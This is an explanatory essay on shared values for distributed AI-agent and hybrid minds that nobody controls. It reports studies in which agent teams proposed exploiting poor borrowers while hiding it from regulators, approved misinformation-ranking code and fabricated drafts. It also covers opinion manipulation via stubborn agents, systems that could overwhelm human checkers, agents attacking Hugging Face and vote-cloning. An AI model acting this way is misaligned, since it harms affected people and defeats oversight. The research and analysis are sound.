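# Designing shared values for distributed and hybrid minds that no one controls

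## What distributed and hybrid minds are, and what it means that no one controls them

A distributed mind is a system of many interacting agents that solves problems or pursues aims as a whole. A research institute is one example, and a network of AI programs that hire one another for parts of a job would be another. The term does not imply that the system is conscious. A hybrid mind is a system whose thinking happens partly in living brains or neural tissue and partly in machines, as when brain cells grow on an electronic chip or a person controls a computer through a device that reads brain signals. Both matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values, because most alignment methods rely on a developer to choose the goals and correct the result. A system with many owners, or with living parts, may have no one in that role.

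An agent, broadly, is anything that takes in information, chooses among actions and pursues an aim, so people and companies qualify. AI researchers mostly use the word for a language model that runs in a loop: the model reasons, acts through a software tool such as a web search, reads the result and repeats. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a system of such agents as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, E is the environment they share, C is who can message whom, and Ω is the orchestration policy, roughly the rules for who does what and when. In an experiment, the researchers choose all four. When the agents belong to different owners, nobody chooses Ω for the whole system, and a mixture of contracts, technical protocols and habit takes its place.

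Some collectives are unified enough to count as group agents, with aims and beliefs that can differ from those of their members. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed this idea. Companies are the usual example, since a firm can stick to a strategy that most of its staff think is wrong. A market is less unified, because prices coordinate the traders but the market as a whole has no goal for the outcome. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that AI agents could end up in both arrangements, as parts of fully automated firms and as traders in agent markets.

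### Where the usual alignment setting fails

Alignment work usually assumes one developer, one model and one set of goals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Constitutional AI has an AI do much of that judging by applying a written list of principles. Tomašev and colleagues observe that such methods suit a world in which the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to perform any task people routinely perform, is a single system built by one institution. That institution could test the system, check how well its behaviour matches what people want, fix the faults and add safeguards before release.

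Most of this control is lost when a system has many owners. No owner can choose goals that bind everyone else, or test a fixed system, since members join, leave and update their software while it runs. A developer who finds a fault can retrain its own model but has no access to the others. The system may not even have a set of goals. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system made up entirely of rational agents, each maximising its own score, need not maximise any score as a whole.

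Hybrid minds depart from the setting in a different way, because some of their parts already have values. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics & Humanities' *Merging Minds* describes the main kinds of device. A brain-computer interface records brain signals and translates them into commands for a machine. A brain-brain interface records from one brain and stimulates another. A brain-computer-brain interface joins several brains and computers in a common task, and the computer may act as a "co-thinker". In this last arrangement, it is hard to say who is thinking or acting, and so which ethical rules apply. A developer can retrain the software but has no right to retrain the people connected to it.

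An invented case illustrates the many-owner problem. A city, a farm cooperative and a wetland trust depend on the same river. Each acts through its own AI agent, and none commands the others. These three are the members of the system, meaning that they take part in it and have aims of their own. They must agree on one of three plans for the river, and each member has scored the plans from 0 to 10 by how well they serve its aims.

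| Member | Plan P | Plan Q | Plan R |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Farm cooperative | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Wetland trust | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Each member has a different favourite, and each favourite is nearly worthless to someone else. P is nearly worthless to the farms, Q to the wetland trust, and R to the city. The three agents form a small distributed mind because together they will make a decision about the river that none of them could make alone. But the table has no row for the river system as a whole, and no member has the authority to add one.

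### Three powers of control

A controller is a party that can set the goals of the whole system, change its parts and stop it. These powers are separate, and a party can hold one without the others. The city can rewrite its own agent's instructions, replace the agent with a better one or switch it off, but it can't do any of this to the wetland trust's agent. Switching off the city's agent doesn't stop the river system either, because the farms and the trust can keep negotiating without it.

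| System | Setting the goals of the whole | Changing the parts | Stopping the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents of many firms that trade services | Nobody; each firm instructs its own agent | Each firm, for its own agent only | Nobody alone; a firm can only withdraw |
| A fleet of agents with one laboratory as owner | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory, if it can find every running copy |
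| Neurons growing on a chip | The laboratory, indirectly, through the signals it feeds the cells | The laboratory: easily for the chip, much less so for the cells | The laboratory |
| People linked through brain-computer interfaces | Nobody; each person brings their own aims | The device maker, for the devices only | Any person can disconnect; the maker may be able to cut the link |

A system with many agents can still have a controller. Krier, a co-author of *Distributional AGI Safety*, separates three levels in an essay for the Cosmos Institute: agents inside one product, agents inside one organisation, and agents from different organisations or individuals that deal with each other. The laboratory's fleet belongs to the first two levels, where somebody still has the authority to change things. The trading firms and the river belong to the third.

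Most real cases will fall between full control and none. A party may control most of the members but not the rest, or may need a week to stop a system that can do its damage in an hour. Running shared infrastructure can also give a party influence. For example, whoever operates the directory that agents use to find each other can shut a member out without owning it or giving it instructions. The agent market that Tomašev and colleagues propose would need some central infrastructure of this kind, and they warn that powerful human interests, or the agent collective itself, could capture it.

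People can also have formal control over a system without being able to exercise it. Suppose a rule says that a person must approve every consequential action. If requests come in by the thousand, nobody can read them all, and Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable system might try to overwhelm or manipulate its human checkers. A stop button may not stop work that an agent has passed to other agents elsewhere, unless someone has kept track of it. Owning an agent doesn't guarantee control either. OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but according to its own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), it discovered their likely role only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

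### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, that general capability may first appear in a network of agents that are each below AGI level but have complementary skills. This hypothesis is one reason to expect powerful systems without a controller.

One example is a financial analysis report produced by four agents. Agent A coordinates the work, sending agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from those filings, and agent D runs code on the figures to look for trends. Agent A then writes up the result. None of the four could have produced the report alone. If enough such combinations become routine across enough kinds of work, the network can do what a general intelligence can do, although no developer set out to build one. The change could be gradual, or sudden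 if somebody introduces a better coordinating program. The network might not need a coordinator at all if agents can find each other and buy the skills they lack. There may be no clear moment when it reaches general intelligence, and people might not notice at first that it has.

The network could include people. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this threatens to make the idea trivial, since a group of capable people with AI tools can already do almost anything. They still count the system as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, while people perform only narrow expert tasks or physical labour. Whether any such network should be called "general" is partly a dispute about definitions. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) defends the label by arguing that human experts also rely mostly on a large store of patterns specific to their field.

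The argument for expecting a patchwork is economic. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, cost too much for the great majority of tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Their demand supports many specialised agents, along with programs that route each job to a suitable one. Common standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, lower the cost of combining them. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network of agents stays sparse, and general capability from combining them comes later or not at all.

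Drexler had described something close to this in 2019, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, AI grows as a widening range of services, each with a bounded task. His example is a translation system, which might need vast knowledge of the world but only turns one text into another. The range as a whole is general because it includes the service of developing new services. Agents are one class of product, and no single agent has to be in charge. Drexler meant the model partly as advice, because he thought bounded services under human guidance would be safer than one powerful agent. Tomašev and colleagues start from a similar structure and worry about what happens if it forms without anyone guiding it.

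### The case for doubt

The hypothesis relies on individual models being patchy, and they have become much less so. *Distributional AGI Safety* puts most models' time horizon on software work below three hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about as far as METR's present tasks can measure reliably.

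Drexler had reached a related conclusion earlier, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a review of his own report. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but that language models let one general technology translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He judged that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that packing everything into a single agent is needlessly complex. But he argued that general models are easy to specialise, through further training or just through their instructions, so many focused services can still be built on them.

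That reply preserves the role of services but weakens the idea that the parts have to be narrow. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, treats collectives mainly as a route from AGI to something beyond it, with members that are already at AGI level. It describes specialisation in today's AI collectives as often superficial, with one general model given different instructions, and says that the gains often come from working in parallel. It also cites estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen between five- and thirteenfold a year since 2023, which could weaken the economic argument for specialised models. Tomašev and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that specialised models may stay slightly cheaper even if frontier models become cheap. However, a slight saving may not cover the cost of coordinating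 several agents.

Experiments suggest that this drawback is substantial. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four team designs in 260 configurations, holding tools, instructions and computing budgets equal. The best team result was an 80.8% relative improvement over a single agent on structured financial reasoning, a task very close to the patchwork paper's own example. On planning tasks where each step constrains the next, every team design did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent already got more than about 45% of a task set right, which is a problem for the hypothesis if single agents keep improving. The large gain on finance also came from teams with a central coordinator. Agents that messaged each other as peers, the design nearest to a system without a controller, gained 9.2% on web browsing.

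Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team passes along. The messages are made out of C, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal single agent therefore does at least as well as the team. Real models use long inputs imperfectly, so a team can catch up when a single agent loses track of what it has read. In tests on questions that require chaining several facts together, with each side limited to 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct and the best team design 38.0%. Even this near tie counts against the view that teams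 think better simply because they are teams, though the models tested, including Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, are no longer recent.

*Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) takes the opposite side and attributes present failures to poor design. It offers a proof that a single model incurs a penalty that grows with the variety of its tasks, while specialists behind a simple router need far less data and far fewer parameters. The proof assumes that the world's tasks fall into separate, fairly simple regions. By the paper's own analysis, the specialists' advantage shrinks as tasks overlap, and the range of work that one language model now does suggests that they overlap a lot.

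So the patchwork hypothesis looks weaker as a forecast of where AGI will first come from, but the many-owner problem does not depend on that forecast. Tran and Kiela's inequality assumes one agent that can read everything, whereas the city's agent cannot read the wetland trust's private files. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) finds multi-agent designs most defensible where the parts really differ, including in their permissions and institutional owners. Even if the city, the farms and the trust all rented the same very general model, their scores for P, Q and R would not change, and each could still switch off only its own copy.

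## Whether aligning each member is enough

Suppose the city, the farm cooperative and the wetland trust all rent the same well-trained model, so each has an agent that is honest and refuses to help with anything illegal or cruel. If that is enough to make the three agents behave well together, a developer's ordinary work on one model would also protect groups, and nobody would need to design values for the river system as a whole.

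There are decent reasons to expect that aligning each member is enough. Members can review each other's work, so a group should catch mistakes and ethical problems that one agent would miss. Agents with the same training should refuse the same things, which makes it harder for one careless member to worsen the others' behavior. And if the members are copies of one model, testing one copy may seem as good as testing them all.

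Aligning each member can fail even if no agent misbehaves. Suppose the river stays healthy as long as at least 40% of its water remains. One member can take 30% without harm, so testing that member's agent alone would reveal no problem. If all three take 30%, only 10% remains. The harm depends on the total, which no single agent controls. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group can lack a property that all its members have, such as corrigibility (accepting correction), and can have dangerous capabilities that none of them has. How often real agents fail this way is an empirical question.

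### One agent against a team of the same agents

The most direct test is in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents running on the same model. The agents in an organisation had different roles, could message each other and worked towards a common goal. Most of the results are for Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic trained to follow a published list of principles called its constitution.

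Ten of the tasks were consultancy jobs, each based on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so the unethical option was usually one that a real company had taken. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent also received a list of the roles and had to simulate the consultants' discussion before writing its report, because otherwise the roles alone might have explained any difference between it and the group.

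Language models then graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on two scales. The business scale came from consulting competitions and included originality, cost savings and how specific the recommendations were. The ethics scale had eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, including discrimination, cruelty and privacy. Shen and colleagues averaged the scores of seven grading models from different companies because models tend to favour their own writing.

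The other two tasks were software projects with measurable results. One was a news recommender, scored on total views and on the share of misinformation among its top 50 articles. The other was a policy for treating suspected sepsis in intensive care, scored on cost per patient and on the share of cases it missed. The researchers gave the false articles more views and made treatment eight times as expensive as discharge, so that doing well on one measure tended to hurt the other.

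Across the tasks, the Opus 4.1 organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agents. In the loan task, a bank tells the consultants that its most profitable borrowers, often poorer households and members of certain minorities, bring in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent as other customers, and asks how to earn more from such borrowers. One of the single agents refused to target them and proposed products to improve their financial health, scoring 7 for ethics and 2 for business. One organisation proposed finding these borrowers through low-income zip codes, steering them into repeated refinancing, and keeping a file of justifications ready for the regulator. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

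On the ten consultancy tasks, single agents led by 2.92 points on the 1–7 ethics scale. Refusals, which score very well on ethics, account for about a fifth of that lead. After the researchers removed every refusal, single agents still led by 2.27 points, so the gap isn't only due to single agents refusing more often.

Crowdworkers found the same gap when they rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They were told to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so that cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave proposals from single agents 0.72 and those from organisations 0.38, while the grading models had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. This check on the grading models is useful but limited, because only one person rated each proposal and none was recruited as an ethicist.

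### How the teams went wrong

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two main causes, one of which was how the work was divided. A manager splits the task into pieces, and anything it leaves out of them tends to be lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns about the consultancy jobs, while agents that only searched the web or projected revenue did their part without raising any. A single agent given the whole request almost always discussed the ethics.

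In one run of the news task, an organisation's documentation listed minimising misinformation as a goal, but another agent had written the ranking code to put articles with higher misinformation scores first, so 88% of the top 50 articles were misinformation. The single agent in the corresponding run reached 20%, which was also far above the 5% limit in its instructions. Whether the organisation's failure counts as misalignment is debatable, since it looks much like an ordinary bug. Shen and colleagues accept that capability failures can cause alignment failures, and readers of the news site see the same articles either way.

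The other cause was that good members failed to correct bad decisions. In the consultancy, agents working on narrow tasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then left the senders out of later emails. Agents that saw a problem often added a caveat or compliance language and let the proposal through, perhaps because their training to be helpful extended to requests from colleagues.

Mutual review is the strongest part of the case for relying on good members, but it did badly here. Coding agents needed a colleague's approval for their work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. One agent approved a strategy that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Shen and colleagues suspect that review can make things worse, because each agent assumes that ethics is someone else's job. They leave stronger remedies, such as dedicated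 monitoring agents, to future work.

The researchers sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, whose structures were hierarchical, flat, arranged around a hub or random. The structure made little difference. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more, and adding even a few of them lowered the ethics score without a proportional gain for the business.

### Whether better members close the gap

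The best evidence for relying on good members comes from the same study. Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when acting as an agent. A newer model could shrink the gap by making teams behave more like single agents. It could also make both more cautious and leave the gap as it was. To tell these apart, they fitted

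score = β₁ · team + β₂ · newer model + β₃ · (team × newer model)

where each variable is 1 if the description applies and 0 if not, and the model also allows for differences between the consultancy tasks. The team effect is β₁ for Opus 4.1 and β₁ + β₃ for Opus 4.5. The table gives it on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
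|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

With the newer model, teams in the consultancy and on the sepsis task scored almost as well on ethics as single agents, but they lost most of their business advantage. On the news task, the newer model raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same 0.213, so the gap between them didn't change. Better training of each member can therefore fix the group, but somebody would have to test the group to know whether it had. Even in the consultancy, the Opus 4.5 teams occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores, on an election campaign and a car plant.

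Of the other three models, Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini teams did poorly at business because the agents often failed to format their emails correctly. OpenAI had not trained either model on Claude's constitution, so the researchers also graded the two models' proposals against OpenAI's published specification and found gaps in only some scenarios. The researchers' blog post about the study is titled *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and "can be" fits the results better than the paper's less careful title. The newest of the five models, Opus 4.5, dates from November 2025, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. The change from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 suggests that numbers like these go out of date quickly.

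### When copies influence each other

Dividing up work isn't the only way for a group to depart from its members' values. Agents also copy each other. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of agents, usually 50, that all ran on the same model and each supported one of two opinions. At every step, one agent, picked at random, saw a list of what all the others supported and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The researchers tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and in almost every case the probability of choosing opinion A followed the same curve:

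P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here m is A's lead in the group, from −1 (everyone supports B) to +1 (everyone supports A), h is the model's own bias towards A, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Take β = 2 and h = 0.2 as an example. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A 69% of the time. If nine in ten agents support B, m is −0.8 and the agent chooses A only 8% of the time. The group then settles at roughly 94% support for B, although every member leans towards A. A group can get stuck like this when β is greater than 1 and

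|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27, and a model with a stronger bias will pull the group back to A. By this measure, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% with GPT-5-mini.

An attacker could exploit this. De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents that leaned towards "gender self-identification" and added 35 stubborn agents that always supported "biological sex classification". The group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 left. For some pairs of opinions, adding stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group was enough to change its view. But when the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, a group returned to its original view even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents.

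The energy result means that a strong enough preference can survive an opposing majority. It is unclear whether safety training makes the important preferences that strong. The agents in this study only picked labels, with no task to do and no arguments to consider, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning or kept it to a minimum. "Misaligned" here means only that a group ends up opposite to where it would go from an even start, even when the choice is between cats and dogs, one of the pairs tested.

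The number of copies also matters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which two agents meet at random and each picks one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five meetings. For every possible memory, the researchers extracted the probability of each word from four models. They then simulated the game from those probabilities, which let them study groups of up to about 10,000 agents.

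Groups sometimes exaggerated or reversed a model's initial preference, and sometimes developed one where the model had none. Llama 3.1 agents slightly preferred "straight" to "gay" at the start, but groups of six or more favoured "gay". GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups leaned towards "African", more strongly as they grew, and the largest chose it every time. The result became certain at group sizes ranging from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

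These results suggest that testing one copy is not as good as testing them all. With a five-meeting memory, an agent can be in 1,365 states, and a test of a fresh agent covers only the one with an empty memory. The rest occur only once the agents start to interact. A small pilot group may not help much either if the behaviour changes at a size the pilot never reaches. However, picking words is very different from doing anything harmful, and all four models are now old.

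### Good instructions that backfire

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports that making more members of a group "aligned" can make the group worse. Fukui ran 1,584 simulations of groups of agents in 16 languages. Iatrogenesis is a medical term for harm caused by treatment. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sexual offenders, had seen patients learn to say the right things without changing what they do, and looked for something similar in language models.

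In the first 150 simulations, Fukui varied how many agents in a group of ten had alignment instructions in their prompts. He measured "collective pathology", his term for group problems such as the suppression of dissent. As the number of agents with these instructions increased, pathology fell by 1.84 standard deviations in English but rose by 0.77 in Japanese. In a further 1,174 simulations across 16 languages, the instructions worked as intended in eight languages and had no effect or made things worse in the other eight. Fukui then told agents to think as individuals, but these agents became the main source of the problems, and the groups still conformed more than 84% of the time.

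This is weaker evidence than the consultancy study. The instructions were only text in a prompt, so the results are little evidence about models whose values come from training. The Japanese result has a p-value of 0.038, which is not strong support for such a surprising claim. When Fukui repeated the tests on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, all three showed the benefit in English, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model. A cautious reading is that a group that behaves well in English needs a separate test in any other language it will use.

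### Reliable groups from unreliable members

If good members can add up to a bad group, flawed members may be able to add up to a good one. Human institutions rely on this. A company, for example, has its accounts audited whether or not it trusts its accountants. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies the idea to a team of AI agents that writes documents. The Composer drafts the text, and the Corroborator compares each claim with the sources. The Critic judges whether the argument is clear and complete, but has no access to the sources, so it can't use them to fill gaps in the draft. The software enforces these limits, which makes them firmer than an instruction that an agent might ignore.

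Waites reports on 474 writing tasks. The Corroborator classified 52% of the drafts it checked as fabricated and sent them back. The team completed 69% of the tasks, after an average of 4.3 rounds of revision, and its quality scores rose by 79% between the first draft and the accepted one. In one case, the team could not do the task honestly because it had to write a literature review from only raw search transcripts. It made things up in the early drafts, but over five rounds of rejection it moved to refusing the task and proposing alternatives, without being told to.

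Waites presents these as observations from a working system, which is fair, because nobody ran the same tasks with a single agent or with a reviewer who could see everything. The fabrication figure and the quality scores come from the system's own agents, all from the Claude 4.5 family, and the system also drafted the paper under Waites's direction. So the structure plausibly helped, but we don't know how much.

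Waites's results may differ from those of Shen and colleagues, who found that structure hardly mattered, because the studies changed different things. Shen and colleagues varied the number of agents, their roles and who could email whom. Waites gave one agent a single thing to check, the evidence to check it with and the power to hold up the work. The reviewers on Shen and colleagues' software team could also reject work, but they had their own code to write and no specific duty to look for ethical problems. If that difference explains the results, adding reviewers will do little unless checking is their main job and the other agents can't bypass them. A controlled experiment could test this by giving the consultancy such a reviewer.

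Aligned members are still worth having, since the share of well-behaved agents had a clear effect in the consultancy and a better model closed most of the gap on two kinds of task. But they don't guarantee an aligned group, so the group needs some design too. That will be harder for the river than for the consultancy or the software team, because the river has neither a designer to assign roles nor a common goal. Its members could agree to appoint a reviewer, but they would first have to agree on what it should check for. Waites could tell the Corroborator to look for fabrication because he had already decided what a good document was. On the river, a reviewer would reject Plan Q if it applied the wetland trust's standards and Plan P if it applied the farms'.

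## Deciding whose values count, and how much

The reviewer's problem would disappear if everyone on the river already accepted the same standards. In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, the biologist Michael Levin argues that humanity has no such standards to offer an AI system. Individual agency, free thinking and physical safety seem uncontroversial to people who inherited Enlightenment values, he writes, but some cultures openly reject them. He argues that every target for alignment comes from some cultural viewpoint and that many people will find it disappointing or even harmful, though he doesn't claim that all values are equally good. Whoever aligns a system therefore has to choose a target and make that choice explicit. Even "keep the river healthy" would be a choice, since it favours Plan R, which the city scores at 0.

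People who disagree about values may still agree on a fair procedure. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, starts from nearly the same premise as Levin. The more people a system has to serve, the fewer values they all share, until only words like "justice" and "welfare" remain, which are too vague to direct a machine. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of continuing governance, in which institutions set the goals and affected people can contest them. This partly answers Levin's worry, because a city official who dislikes Plan R could still accept losing a fair vote. But the list of voters has to be settled before any vote, and the members can't settle it by voting, since anyone they leave off has no reason to accept the result. Levin's demand for openness therefore applies to the list as much as to the values.

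The list can also determine the outcome. If the members add up their scores, P gets 19, Q gets 18 and R gets 14, so P wins. Suppose that a fishing village downstream, which has no agent, would score the three plans at 2, 4 and 9. Including the village changes the totals to 21, 22 and 23, which reverses the order. Adding is only one way to combine scores, but any other rule would also require a decision about whose scores to use.

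### Who could be a member

Owners are the obvious candidates because they pay for the agents, can switch them off, and can be held responsible in court. Users have a claim too, because they give the instructions and often know more than the owner about what a plan would do. For example, an engineer in the city's water department may understand the river much better than the council does. But users often work for the owner, and in that case including both would count the same interest twice.

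LaCroix groups owners and users with developers and regulators and calls them all shareholders. The people the system affects are stakeholders. LaCroix expects the most serious misalignment where the two groups don't overlap. For example, the communities that predictive policing software affects most are the least able to correct it. This is a good argument for counting the fishing village. Deciding where to stop is harder, because a decision about a river affects nearly everyone in the region a little. The members could give outsiders a smaller weight than their own, or a right to object instead of a vote.

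Whether AI agents should count in their own right is more disputed. LaCroix holds that an AI agent has no inherent values, only the objectives people program into it. If so, the farms' agent should carry only the farms' values, and counting it alongside the farms would count them twice. But Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that today's agents already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users, because the goals come from training, prompts and stored memories that nobody fully controls. Levin goes further and suggests that even very simple built systems have motivations that nobody put there, though he admits the idea is highly controversial.

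But having a goal doesn't by itself earn an agent a vote. To be counted, an agent needs interests that matter for their own sake. If the farms' agent drifts away from its instructions, the farms have a faulty agent, and the river doesn't gain a fourth member. Arbel and colleagues want the law to reward and punish AI agents, but only because this would improve the agents' behaviour, and they say their argument doesn't depend on consciousness.

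Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that machine minds could have interests that matter morally. They propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. The argument applies only to machines that meet these conditions, and nobody has shown that present AI agents do. Hybrid minds need a separate answer because living neural tissue might have interests for other reasons. For now, it seems more workable to have agents represent only the values of the people they act for, although this rule would completely ignore the interests of any agents that do have them.

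A further, practical reason for caution is that whoever builds an agent can choose what it wants. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind whose only desire is for at least fourteen stars to exist. An owner could deliberately build agents that sincerely want Plan Q, and then ask the river to respect their wishes.

Future members raise a similar difficulty. On a strict "person-affecting" view, people have duties only to those who already exist, so the children who will farm beside the river don't count. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this view would also remove any moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and that most people reject it for that reason. A milder version gives existing people more weight than future people. But if future members count at all, a member could strengthen its case by announcing that it will create a thousand agents next year. One way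 to prevent this is to count the future people who will have to live with the plan and ignore any agents a current member could create at will.

### Copying, splitting and merging

Suppose the farm cooperative starts a second copy of its agent, and the river counts each agent separately. The totals for P, Q and R become 20, 28 and 18, so Q wins, even though there are no new farmers and nobody has changed their mind. Shulman and Bostrom call copies like this "voting-clones". A new human, they note, takes nine months to produce and arrives as a baby, while software copies can vote at once and need only hardware to run on.

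The other members could respond in the same way.

| Agents that count | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each member | 19 | 18 | 14 | P |
| Farms run two | 20 | 28 | 18 | Q |
| Farms run two, city runs four | 50 | 46 | 18 | P |
| Farms run two, trust runs three | 36 | 32 | 38 | R |
| City and trust merge theirs into one | 10 | 14 | 9 | Q |

The city needs four copies to cancel out the farms' two, because with three there would only be a tie and the wetland trust would get its own favourite. The river plan would depend on who can afford the most computing.

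Merging has the opposite effect. Suppose the city and the trust share one agent to save money, and it reports the average of their scores (9, 4 and 5). Both prefer P to Q, but they now have one vote instead of two, so Q wins. A rule that counts agents therefore puts members at a disadvantage when they cooperate.

Splitting is harder to judge, because agents routinely divide up work for ordinary reasons. Arbel and colleagues open with an invented case in which a man accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his home internet. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies, and one of the agents routes his traffic through a defence contractor's network. Afterwards, nobody can say which agent was responsible, or even how many there were. On the river, the farms might honestly want one agent for the orchards and one for the rice fields. They would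 start out identical, but after a year of different work they might score the plans differently, and it would no longer be obvious that one of them is an extra vote.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds had the same political rights as people, ordinary democratic principles would give control, including over property and welfare payments, to whichever minds multiplied fastest. A universal basic income would run out of money, or shrink until it could support a digital mind but not a human.

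### What counts as one agent

A rule about copies must specify what they are copies of. In *The Pando Problem*, the AI safety researcher Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from a single root system. Cutting down one trunk doesn't kill the others, so each looks like a separate tree, but the grove is also arguably one organism. Whether to count it as one organism or many depends on the purpose of the question.

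Suppose all three members of the river rent the same model, the farms run two copies of their agent, and each running agent handles five conversations. The river then has one model, three owners, four running agents and twenty conversations. Kulveit lists other candidates, such as a family of successive models, or a character that developers could recreate by training a different model.

Most philosophers who have written about this reject the model as the unit. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) summarise the reasons in *Where is the Mind?*: a model is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different settings that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it. On the river, counting models would give the city, the farms and the trust one vote between them, even though they disagree. Hardware is no better as the unit, because one chip can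 serve many conversations at once, and a single conversation can move from a server in New York to others in Texas and California.

That leaves the conversation, which philosophers define in two ways. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, identifies the AI with a thread of conversation and its memory. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the "virtual instance", which is one model running in one conversation. If a service switches models halfway through a conversation, Chalmers would count one AI, while Beckmann and Butlin would count two.

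The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects both views. He argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting partner in the conversation is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward its own internal processing of the earlier text. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, predicting the 101st word fragment draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. This answers Birch fairly well on continuity, but it doesn't show that a conversation has interests, and Beckmann and Butlin don't claim to have settled where the mind is. Conversations would also work very badly as voting units, because anyone can open a new one in seconds.

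Character fails for a different reason. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) argues that people can recognise a reply as typical of Claude without knowing which model or conversation produced it, or whether any single individual did. Another model or a human parodist could produce the same style. Asking the agent what it is won't help much either. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) holds that an AI's model of itself affects its behaviour, but Loi points out that an AI's willingness to adopt a boundary doesn't establish that the boundary is real.

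The river case doesn't need one answer for every purpose, which fits a view Beckmann and Butlin mention, that the right count may vary with context. The unit is the model for fixing a fault in training, and the conversation for establishing what an agent promised. For voting, it can be the owner, as long as agents only carry other people's values. If agents turned out to have interests of their own, we could no longer avoid the philosophers' question.

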